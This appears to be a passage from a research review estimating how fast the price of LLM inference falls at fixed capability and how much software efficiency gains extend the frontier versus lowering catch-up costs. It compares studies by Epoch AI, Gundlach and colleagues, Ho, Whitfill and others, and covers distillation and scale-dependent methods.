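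Price studies differ mainly in which of these terms they include and whether they hold capability fixed. The simplest studies track only token prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law: Price Evolution, Production Frontiers, and Market Competition in Large Language Model Inference Services* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026.

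That is roughly a 60-fold fall in three years, or fourfold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also compares GPT-3, which cost $60 in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025, and the yearly rate is again about fourfold. But Gemini 2.0 Flash does better on most benchmarks than GPT-4, which cost $30, so the price of a fixed capability must have fallen more than fourfold a year.

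### Token prices at a fixed capability

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI held capability fixed by choosing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reached it. Zhu's survey of price studies notes that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For one score, it fell 40-fold a year. Scher made a similar calculation with the Artificial Analysis index and found yearly falls between 3-fold and 970-fold, with a median of 37-fold.

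These figures leave out $T$, so they tend to exaggerate how fast useful work gets cheaper when newer models write longer answers.

Zhu's index also follows token prices but falls far more slowly. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The index roughly halves each year if August 2026 is included, but that month's prices came from a different source. Zhu estimated how posted prices varied with capability across all the models on sale, while Cottier and colleagues followed only the cheapest model above a capability threshold. A very cheap new model can greatly lower the minimum price without changing the general price level much.

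That explains only part of the gap. Zhu also found that the lowest token price fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold a year among those above the 75th percentile. Much of the remaining difference may come from the period and the choice of capability level, since many of the models above Zhu's median had been on sale for some time.

Zhu found that the price of a given model fell only about 7% a year after release. The index's larger declines came in a few months when cheap new models arrived, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini in February 2025 and GPT-5 nano in September. Between January and July 2026, the index did not fall. It uses list prices, and large customers may pay less. If their discounts grew over the period, the prices they paid fell faster than the index.

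### The cost of completing the work

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) accounted for token use by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available token prices, which they took from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Their main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model, since a buyer who cares about value would choose among those.

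The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of practice papers for AIME, an American mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall. Gundlach and colleagues put the range at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They say their figures are much lower than Cottier and colleagues' because they counted token use, started from a later date and included more models.

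Roodman's average of 13-fold a year also measures the cost of reaching a score, so it accounts for longer answers. The cost fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The 725-fold fall on GPQA Diamond was unusually quick, at about 80-fold a year.

CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates an even faster fall. The neuroscience software company used Artificial Analysis's cost per task and found in August 2026 that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

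| Source | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | Lowest token price at a set score | From 2023 to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a set score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 10× |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a set score | Since 2023 | 13× |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a set capability | Year to August 2026 | 30× |
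| Zhu | Listed token prices, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |

Zhu also tried to measure the price of completed tasks, but the data can't show whether it fell or stopped falling. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so Zhu could not use them to test the 13-fold estimate.

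A reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that benchmark costs leave out the retries, checks and human approval that open-ended work also involves, and that the full cost of such work would fall much more slowly. This seems likely wherever people do the checking, because the 13-fold annual fall in benchmark costs does not extend to their wages.

### Prices fall fastest at first

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached performance level initially falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive and the technology improves.

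Prices seem to fall faster at high scores. Gundlach and colleagues found that they fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They suggest that distillation and other technical changes may have helped the more capable models most. But models also reached the high scores more recently, and some of the difference could arise because prices fall fastest soon after a capability appears. If so, an average rate would understate the fall for a new capability and overstate it for one that has been available for years.

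### How much of the fall comes from better methods

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They therefore treated the slower price decline among open-weight models as mostly technical, and the extra decline in the wider market as a sign of shrinking margins. They then removed the effect of hardware, which had been getting about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance.

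| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Extra fall beyond open-weight models | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Remainder | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The first row is the product of the last three. The remainder, about threefold a year, is their estimate of algorithmic progress. It combines changes in $T$ and $O$ and includes better training data and distillation as well as better algorithms in the narrow sense.

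The wide 90% intervals, which run from about 1.5-fold to 7-fold or 8-fold, make the close agreement between the two benchmarks less impressive. The result also depends on using only the best-value models. Across all open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, the price fell just 1.2-fold a year, which is less than hardware improvements alone would produce.

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the price decline came from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. If losses per task grew, prices fell faster than costs, and the 13-fold rate overstates technical progress. Prices for open-weight models are less prone to this error, as long as the companies hosting them are not also selling below cost.

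### Record scores cost more each year

Although achieving any given score gets cheaper, the cost of running the model with the best score has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the increase at 3-fold to 18-fold a year across their three benchmarks. The estimate is based on only seven record-setting models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks, so the direction is more certain than the rate.

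The best models are often larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high reasoning setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, the scores of best-value models improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and programming. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had improved models in those areas without directly making them more expensive to run.

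A capability that first appears at a higher price takes longer to become cheap. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a $3,000 task would take about 2.7 years to reach $3, and a $30 task would take under 11 months. At the 75-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities, the $3,000 task would take about 1.6 years, but only if that early pace lasted.

### What prices and training compute reveal about each other

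The price of using a model with a given capability can fall even if training one takes as much compute as before. By the standard approximation, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The smaller model then needs about a tenth of the operations per token in use. If the two are equally capable, a developer that switches to the smaller one can cut its prices sharply without saving any training compute. Better hardware and lower margins can also reduce prices without changing the number of operations needed for training.

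The two rates should also differ in size. Gundlach and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a model's parameter count grows with the square root of its training compute. Operations per token grow roughly in proportion to the parameter count. If developers followed that rule exactly, a 16-fold fall in training compute would cut operations per token only fourfold, and a 60-fold fall would cut them about eightfold. A threefold yearly gain in running efficiency would correspond to a ninefold yearly fall in training compute.

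The threefold algorithmic gain in *The Price of Progress* and Scher's 16-fold median are not far apart on this rough conversion. But many developers depart from the rule by training small models on unusually large amounts of text, and reasoning models change the number of tokens per task. Scher took the price evidence as a small reason to lower his estimate of the catch-up rate.

Training and running costs can even move in opposite directions, as they did with the Qwen models. A higher running cost would hardly matter for a harmful use that needs only a few successful answers, but if the use needs millions, the running cost could remain an obstacle long after training had become affordable.

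## How much efficiency gains extend the frontier

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model released so far. GPT-5 was far better, partly because of better algorithms and data. To measure how much they contributed, we would need to know how much compute it would have taken to match GPT-5 with the methods of early 2023. Nobody has trained such a model or is likely to, because it would be very expensive and the resulting system would be outdated.

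Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that records of past models cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of the time. The catch-up rate doesn't have this problem, because it compares models that exist.

Distillation makes the two rates easy to confuse because it cuts the cost of an existing capability without helping the developer with the most compute build anything better. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that how much efficiency gains extend the frontier also depends on which old method is the baseline, because some methods gain more from extra compute than others.

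### Substitutes for the missing model

Researchers can extrapolate from small models. In the comparison of transformers with LSTMs, the models used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions extended to 10²³ FLOP.

Another way to estimate efficiency gains is to compare old and new models trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU. Ho compared its score with those of other GPT models without reasoning training and estimated a software gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. However, larger GPT models had already reached such scores, so this comparison mostly measures catch-up rather than gains at the frontier.

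Most other estimates come from statistical analysis of many released models. This analysis has to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more compute, which is difficult because software has improved as compute has grown.

### An estimate from model families

Ho and colleagues treat a model's software quality, $b$, as the part of its capability score that doesn't come from compute. They calculate it by subtracting $k \ln F$ from the score, using the slope $k$ from the LLaMA families.

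Grok 4 and GPT-5 make a good example. On Ho and colleagues' index, Grok 4 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, with about a fifth of the compute. With the average slope of 0.168, GPT-5's $b$ is higher by

$$(2.65 - 2.51) + 0.168 \ln 5 \approx 0.41$$

which means that GPT-5's methods were more than 11 times as efficient.

Ho and colleagues then fitted a line to $b$ over time, using only models that had the highest capability score when they came out and excluding distilled ones. The sixfold yearly gain comes from this fit. Because the line follows the best models, it is closer to a measure of the frontier than any estimate of falling costs.

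The slope $k$ comes from 12 LLaMA models that are much further from the frontier. The largest LLaMA 2 model used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a six-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The sixfold figure therefore assumes that extra compute helps as much at the frontier as it did for these smaller models. The 95% interval runs from no gain to 10-fold with the LLaMA 2 slope, and from 7-fold to 50-fold with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

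Ho and colleagues also tried other methods:

| How they estimated the gain | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from model families, best-scoring models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Slope from model families, models with the highest $b$ | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Slope from model families, with distilled models included | 5× | 2× to 40× |
| Slope from all models, best-scoring models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
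| Slope from all models, models with the highest $b$ | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Least compute used at a similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The 2.7-fold and 20-fold results differ mainly in whether the fit includes release date. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ for the lower result by fitting a single line of capability against compute to models of all dates. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so this method attributes to compute some of the gains that came from software. They included release date for the higher result to separate the two effects, but compute and software rose so closely together that the data barely determine how much each contributed.

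The 10-fold result is a catch-up rate, since it compares models of similar capability. The ninefold result tracks the most efficient methods, regardless of which developer had them. A developer with very efficient methods may not have the best model yet but could make a large jump in capability if it obtained more compute.

### Developers with different software

The efficiency gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5, released about a month apart, was larger than the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for a whole year. The 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the result in either direction.

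If the developers with the best methods also gather the most data, a statistical model will attribute too much of their success to data and underestimate software progress. If developers with weaker methods compensate with more data, the model will underestimate how useful data is and overestimate software progress.

Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. In the simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and software quality gave an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 gave 93%.

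Some evidence suggests that the actual bias was upward. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent describing how error falls with more data is about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. If this bias explains the whole difference, the study overstated the growth rate about ninefold, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 1.13-fold. Whitfill called this a first-pass estimate and noted that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

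The sixfold estimate is less vulnerable to this problem because it takes $k$ from models that share one developer's methods. The regression on compute and date lacks this safeguard, which is a good reason to give its 20-fold result less weight.

### Evidence from longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon instead of a benchmark index. Their estimate comes from the equation

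$$g_A = \frac{g_Y}{\gamma} - g_C$$

where $g_A$, $g_Y$ and $g_C$ are the yearly growth rates of software efficiency, the time horizon and training compute, in natural-log units. The slope $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon grows when training compute rises by 1%. They estimated it at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 per year. Dividing this by $\gamma$ gives a growth rate of about 2.6 for effective compute, or roughly 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves a software gain of about 3.5-fold a year (95% interval 2 to 37).

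METR mostly tests leading models, so growth in the time horizon describes the frontier. The slope again comes from smaller open-weight models, and Whitfill and colleagues advised caution in applying it elsewhere. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and tested the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does.

They also found that the time horizon levelled off slightly in the largest models. If extra compute helps less at that scale, software must account for more of the frontier's progress. But the levelling may have occurred because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the points fitted a straight line better. The LLaMA slopes that Ho and colleagues used may have the same flaw.

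The time horizon has grown faster since 2023, doubling every 131 days according to METR. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines that figure with Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that software accounted for 46% of the growth (range 31% to 71%). On those figures, software alone would lengthen the time horizon about 2.4-fold a year.

The 46% share for software comes from the longer period, when the time horizon grew more slowly. If training compute kept growing about fivefold a year while time horizon growth sped up, the extra growth must have come from software. The equation then puts software's share at about 62% and its yearly gain at about 14-fold, four times the original estimate.

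### A larger role for compute

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates a much smaller role for software. The study covers 809 models without reasoning training, released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converts them to log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 100%. It then splits each score into the effects of compute, progress shared by all developers, the developer's own methods, and anything particular to the model.

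Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 units of log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9 units, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3. The remaining effect was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute and its developer's record. Mertens and colleagues concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

Mertens and colleagues' figure for GPT-4.5's compute looks too high. They used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. But even if GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, compute would still contribute about 2.2 of the 2.5 units. They also found the same general pattern when they left out all estimates from that outside source.

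The choice of slope makes more difference. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 units across all models, but only 0.47 among the 61 larger models from major developers. Under Mertens and colleagues' conversion, shared software progress over the study was 7.5-fold for all models, but the coefficients for those 61 imply about 50-fold. The first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly rates are roughly 3.4-fold and 11-fold. The higher figure is imprecise, but it comes from the models nearest the frontier.

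In the same data, the least compute that a major developer used to score 15% fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. This fits the view that software matters more for catching up than for advancing the frontier. However, the study leaves out reasoning models, which have set the records since late 2024. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but it mattered less.

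### An overall guess

Ho reviewed most of this evidence and guessed that software improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The guess covers all training compute, including the later stages in which models learn to reason.

By Ho's definition, this is a catch-up rate, and it describes the frontier only if the curves of capability against compute stay parallel. The evidence behind it combines MIRI's catch-up analysis, which estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, with the studies of leading models.

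The largest gap in the evidence concerns training after the first stage, because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a one-off gain of roughly 10-fold on tests such as GPQA. The only yearly rate for these later stages in Ho's collection is an informal estimate of threefold a year, which Anthropic's safety policy gave without explanation.

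### Dividing the frontier's progress

Epoch AI's capability index allows a more recent check. We can take the total progress of the best released models, subtract what extra compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to software.

Epoch AI fitted the trend of 14 ECI points a year to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini (137 in September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (162 in June 2026). The earlier trend of 6 points a year runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. No model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 by mid-August 2026, when the trend line had reached 164. That two-point gap is within the normal scatter, and on 5 November Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the rate at 14 points a year.

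On the same page, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold.

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points, so $k$ is 10. A fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold step, so it adds 7 points. Software must then have added the other 7, or half the total. With compute growing by a factor of $g$ each year, the frontier software gain is

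$$G = \frac{10^{14/k}}{g} = \frac{10^{1.4}}{5} \approx 5$$

The table gives the result for other values of $k$ and $g$, with software's share of the 14 points in brackets.

| ECI points per tenfold increase in compute ($k$) | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 2× a year | Compute does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20× (65%) | 50× (85%) | 100× (100%) |
| 10 | 5× (50%) | 13× (78%) | 25× (100%) |
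| 14 | 2× (30%) | 5× (70%) | 10× (100%) |

"Software" here means everything except training compute. It includes letting a model reason for longer on each test question, which improves scores but makes the model more expensive to run.

Epoch AI's latest scores support a similar range for $k$. The largest LLaMA 2 model took ten times the compute of the smallest and scores 15 points higher, so $k$ is about 15. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times the compute of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, so $k$ is about 8. Comparing the middle and largest Llama 3.1 models gives a $k$ of less than 5, which would imply a software gain of more than 200-fold a year. That is far above the other estimates for the frontier, and the two models' scores are too uncertain to support it.

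The earlier trend, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, provides a test of the method. If $k$ is 10 and compute grew fivefold a year, compute alone should have added 7 points a year. The frontier gained only 6 points a year, which would mean that software got worse. A $k$ of 7 avoids this absurd result but implies that software improved only 1.4-fold a year.

A more likely explanation is that the record-setting models' compute grew more slowly than fivefold a year. The fivefold trend follows the largest training runs, which don't always produce the best models. Grok 4, the largest known run, never held the ECI record, and GPT-5 soon set a new record with far less compute. Ho has also noted that capabilities improved for about a year without much growth in training compute.

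The twofold column may therefore be more accurate for recent models than the fivefold one, and software has probably accounted for more than half of the frontier's progress since late 2024. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because developers rarely disclose how much compute their best models take. Together, the two columns run from 2-fold to 50-fold, which happens to match Ho's interval. The middle of that range is below MIRI's estimates of catch-up, but the two overlap too much to show that software progress is slower at the frontier.

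Other publications from 2026 use lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* combines fivefold growth in training compute with a twofold to sixfold gain a year from algorithms. The algorithmic range comes from 2024 research on the compute needed for equal performance, so it is an older catch-up rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate but says effective compute, including hardware and spending, grows only about tenfold a year, a figure it describes as conservative. The ECI trend implies growth that slow only if $k$ is as high as 14. If $k$ is 10, effective compute is growing 25-fold a year.

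### What happens if compute slows

Training compute may not keep growing at its present rate. Part of the growth has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster. If $k$ is 10, the frontier would then gain about 1.5 fewer ECI points a year from compute.

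The loss could be larger, because researchers also need compute to test new methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this experimental compute, rather than the number of researchers, limits software progress. In their model, halving the growth of all research and training compute would halve the growth of the time horizon, because software progress would slow too. When they allowed for the contribution of researchers, the reduction was still about 45%. If they are right, software's share of past progress overstates how much software could improve capabilities without more compute.

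## Why the two rates differ

The two rates can differ because an improvement's benefit can depend on the amount of training compute. A technique that saves small developers a great deal but the largest developers almost nothing lowers the cost of existing capabilities and does little to extend the frontier. Other techniques extend the frontier with little effect on that cost, because they greatly improve large models but hardly help small ones.

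### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation has the most uneven effect on the two rates. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train, a 33-fold reduction. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which served as the "teacher", so the reduction is possible only after someone has trained the larger model.

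The teacher also limits what the "student" can learn. If the largest training runs so far have used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can let a much smaller run reach the same capability, but it doesn't make a 10²⁵ FLOP run produce a better model. The experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) are consistent with this. Students did better than models trained in the ordinary way only if their teacher was large enough and well enough trained. For any given teacher, ordinary training worked better once the student's own compute budget was large enough.

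Distillation can still contribute to a new record if a developer combines it with other training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was distilled partly from GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. If the frontier includes only released models, a model distilled from an unreleased one can also set the record.

It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves for current models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete. One piece of evidence comes from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek distilled into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems.

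The smaller students lost more accuracy, and they lost more on GPQA Diamond than on MATH. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 97% on MATH and 72% on GPQA Diamond. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94% and 62%. One with 1.5 billion scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get 25%. A follower that wants one narrow ability can therefore save far more compute than one that wants a good general model. For broad capabilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

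A saving like this comes once, soon after the stronger model becomes available. A fivefold saving multiplies the measured annual catch-up rate by five in a study that covers one year, but only by about 1.4 in a study that covers five. This may partly explain why prices fall fastest when a capability is new.

Distillation also ties progress among small models to progress at the frontier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason running a model of a given quality takes about a third as much computation each year. As the best models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and reach levels of quality that used to require a bigger model. If Byrnes is right, this part of the price decline would slow if frontier models stopped improving.

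### Knowing that it can be done

Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half the compute. Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient, so the team mostly saved time.

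Reasoning models spread in the same way. DeepSeek released R1 a few months after OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The tenfold difference may have several causes, including better methods and distillation.

The leader gets no such help, because nobody has shown that its next step will work. Published methods can raise both rates, because large companies read smaller companies' research and researchers move between them. But a method that leaks from a leading company helps only those who didn't already have it.

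Copying doesn't remove most of a follower's costs, either. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even a follower that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them.

### Where the comparison starts

Some of the measured drop in the compute needed to match an existing model occurs because the first model was trained inefficiently. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million hours of chip time to train. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it with 2.8 million hours on less powerful chips. If Meta's methods were unusually inefficient for their time, much of that 11-fold saving was already possible before DeepSeek did any work.

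This cause raises the catch-up rate without affecting the frontier software gain. In MIRI's analysis, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 together inflated the average yearly saving by about 30%.

Training towards benchmarks has a similar effect, and distilled models seem especially prone to it. OpenAI's "mini" models come close to the full versions on many tests but often do worse when a task requires a lot of factual knowledge. Nobody has measured how much this adds to the catch-up rate. Ho would lower estimates of software progress only slightly, because models do apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

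Longer reasoning also makes training look more efficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without it. The leading models also gain from longer reasoning, so it makes the two rates differ only if cheaper models gain more, and it is not clear that they do.

### Methods that work best at large scale

All of these causes favour the follower, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that scale-dependent innovations favour the leader. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result. An innovation is scale-dependent if this gain grows with training compute.

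Their main evidence is a comparison of transformers with LSTMs, in which the transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as the models got larger. The largest LSTM had 11 million parameters and the largest transformer had 29 million, both tiny by current standards.

They then undid four later improvements to the transformer, including changes to how it tracks word order and keeps its internal values stable. The older version needed only about 1.3 times as much compute, and this ratio barely changed with scale. If the improvements had worked independently, it would have needed 3.4 times as much. Combining the gains that inventors report for each technique will therefore exaggerate total progress.

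The other strongly scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute. Guidance from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, was to put most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. In 2022, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the Chinchilla model, showed that the two should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction using published scaling laws and did not test it experimentally. The calculated gain is small around 10²⁰ FLOP and approaches tenfold in the largest runs they considered.

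At 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the combined improvements give an extrapolated gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The move to transformers accounts for 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction for almost tenfold, which leaves about 2.5-fold for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, these two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain is 6,930-fold, and the same two changes make up 89% of it.

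### How scale changes the order

A short calculation shows what this does to the two rates. Suppose a new method's gain over the old one is

$$g(F) = aF^{s}$$

where $F$ is the compute of the model trained with the new method, $a$ is a constant and $s$ describes how the gain changes with scale. A leader has trained a model with the old method. With the new method, anyone can match that model with $R$ times less compute, so $R$ is the saving from catch-up. If the leader instead spends as much compute as before, it uses $R$ times more than it needs for a match, and the gain at that scale is larger by a factor of $R^{s}$. The leader's gain is therefore

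$$G = R^{1+s}$$

When $s$ is zero, $G$ equals $R$, as in the parallel-lines model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that each year the gain over the LSTM grew by 63% and frontier compute grew 4.2-fold, which makes $s$ about 0.34. If a method with this $s$ made an existing capability ten times cheaper, it would give the leader as much benefit as 22 times more compute.

Distillation is the opposite case. DistilBERT had a 33-fold advantage at 3% of BERT's compute, but a developer that used as much compute as BERT would gain no advantage by distilling from it. That corresponds to an $s$ of −1, so $G$ is 1 however much compute distillation saves.

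A positive $s$ also widens the gap between rich and poor developers. If $s$ is 0.34, a leader with 100 times the compute of a follower gains almost five times as much from the same invention. In the earlier example, the leader's 20-point lead would grow to about 27 points even if both adopted the new method on the same day.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough compute to use them. A developer without that compute gains nothing from further inventions until it buys more chips. Real methods probably depend less on compute, since transformers beat LSTMs even in very small models.

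### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a comparison at 2 × 10²³ FLOP extends the trend more than a millionfold, and a small error in the slope would greatly change the 846-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues also had little research to guide them in scaling LSTMs. Turning off one standard setting lowered an LSTM's error from 6.5 to 5.9. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap with the transformer or even change how the gap grows.

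The experiments measured prediction error, not performance on tasks, and did not test better training data or the later stages of training. The finding that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs is more certain than the size of the difference. An earlier study of speech models found the same pattern.

The result's meaning for current models is less clear, because developers adopted transformers years ago and cannot gain again by switching from LSTMs. A series of ever-larger transformers appears to show rapid algorithmic progress when compared with an LSTM, but shows none when compared with an earlier transformer of the same design. Estimates of the frontier software gain therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

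The gains from more recent techniques may also depend on scale. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts of the network, which saves computation. Gundlach and colleagues treated this saving as a constant twofold gain. Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain was larger and kept growing with compute. Their estimates differ widely, with one finding a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

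The gains from reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models tend to stop improving at a much lower level. Forethought considers this dependence likely but unproven, since no experiment has measured how the gains change with compute. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the frontier's progress since late 2024.

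### Techniques that help at every scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. They estimated gains from published results, then tested five techniques in small versions of GPT-2. A gain below 1 means that the technique made training less efficient.

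| Technique | Their classification | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three combined | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

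The first two techniques reduce the computation a transformer needs to relate each token to earlier ones. They harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one. This fits the theory, but neither technique was useful even at the larger size, so the experiment shows only the beginning of the expected pattern.

The results for the compute-independent group are more surprising, because the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If the gain kept shrinking as models grew, these techniques would help followers more than leaders. But the decline could be an accident of the set-up, since the experiment used only two model sizes and stopped training long before the models had finished learning.

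The large gains in the study come from other researchers' papers. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20-fold to 50-fold gain for the transformer, based on translation systems, and a 7-fold to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, which differ in much more than the use of mixture-of-experts.

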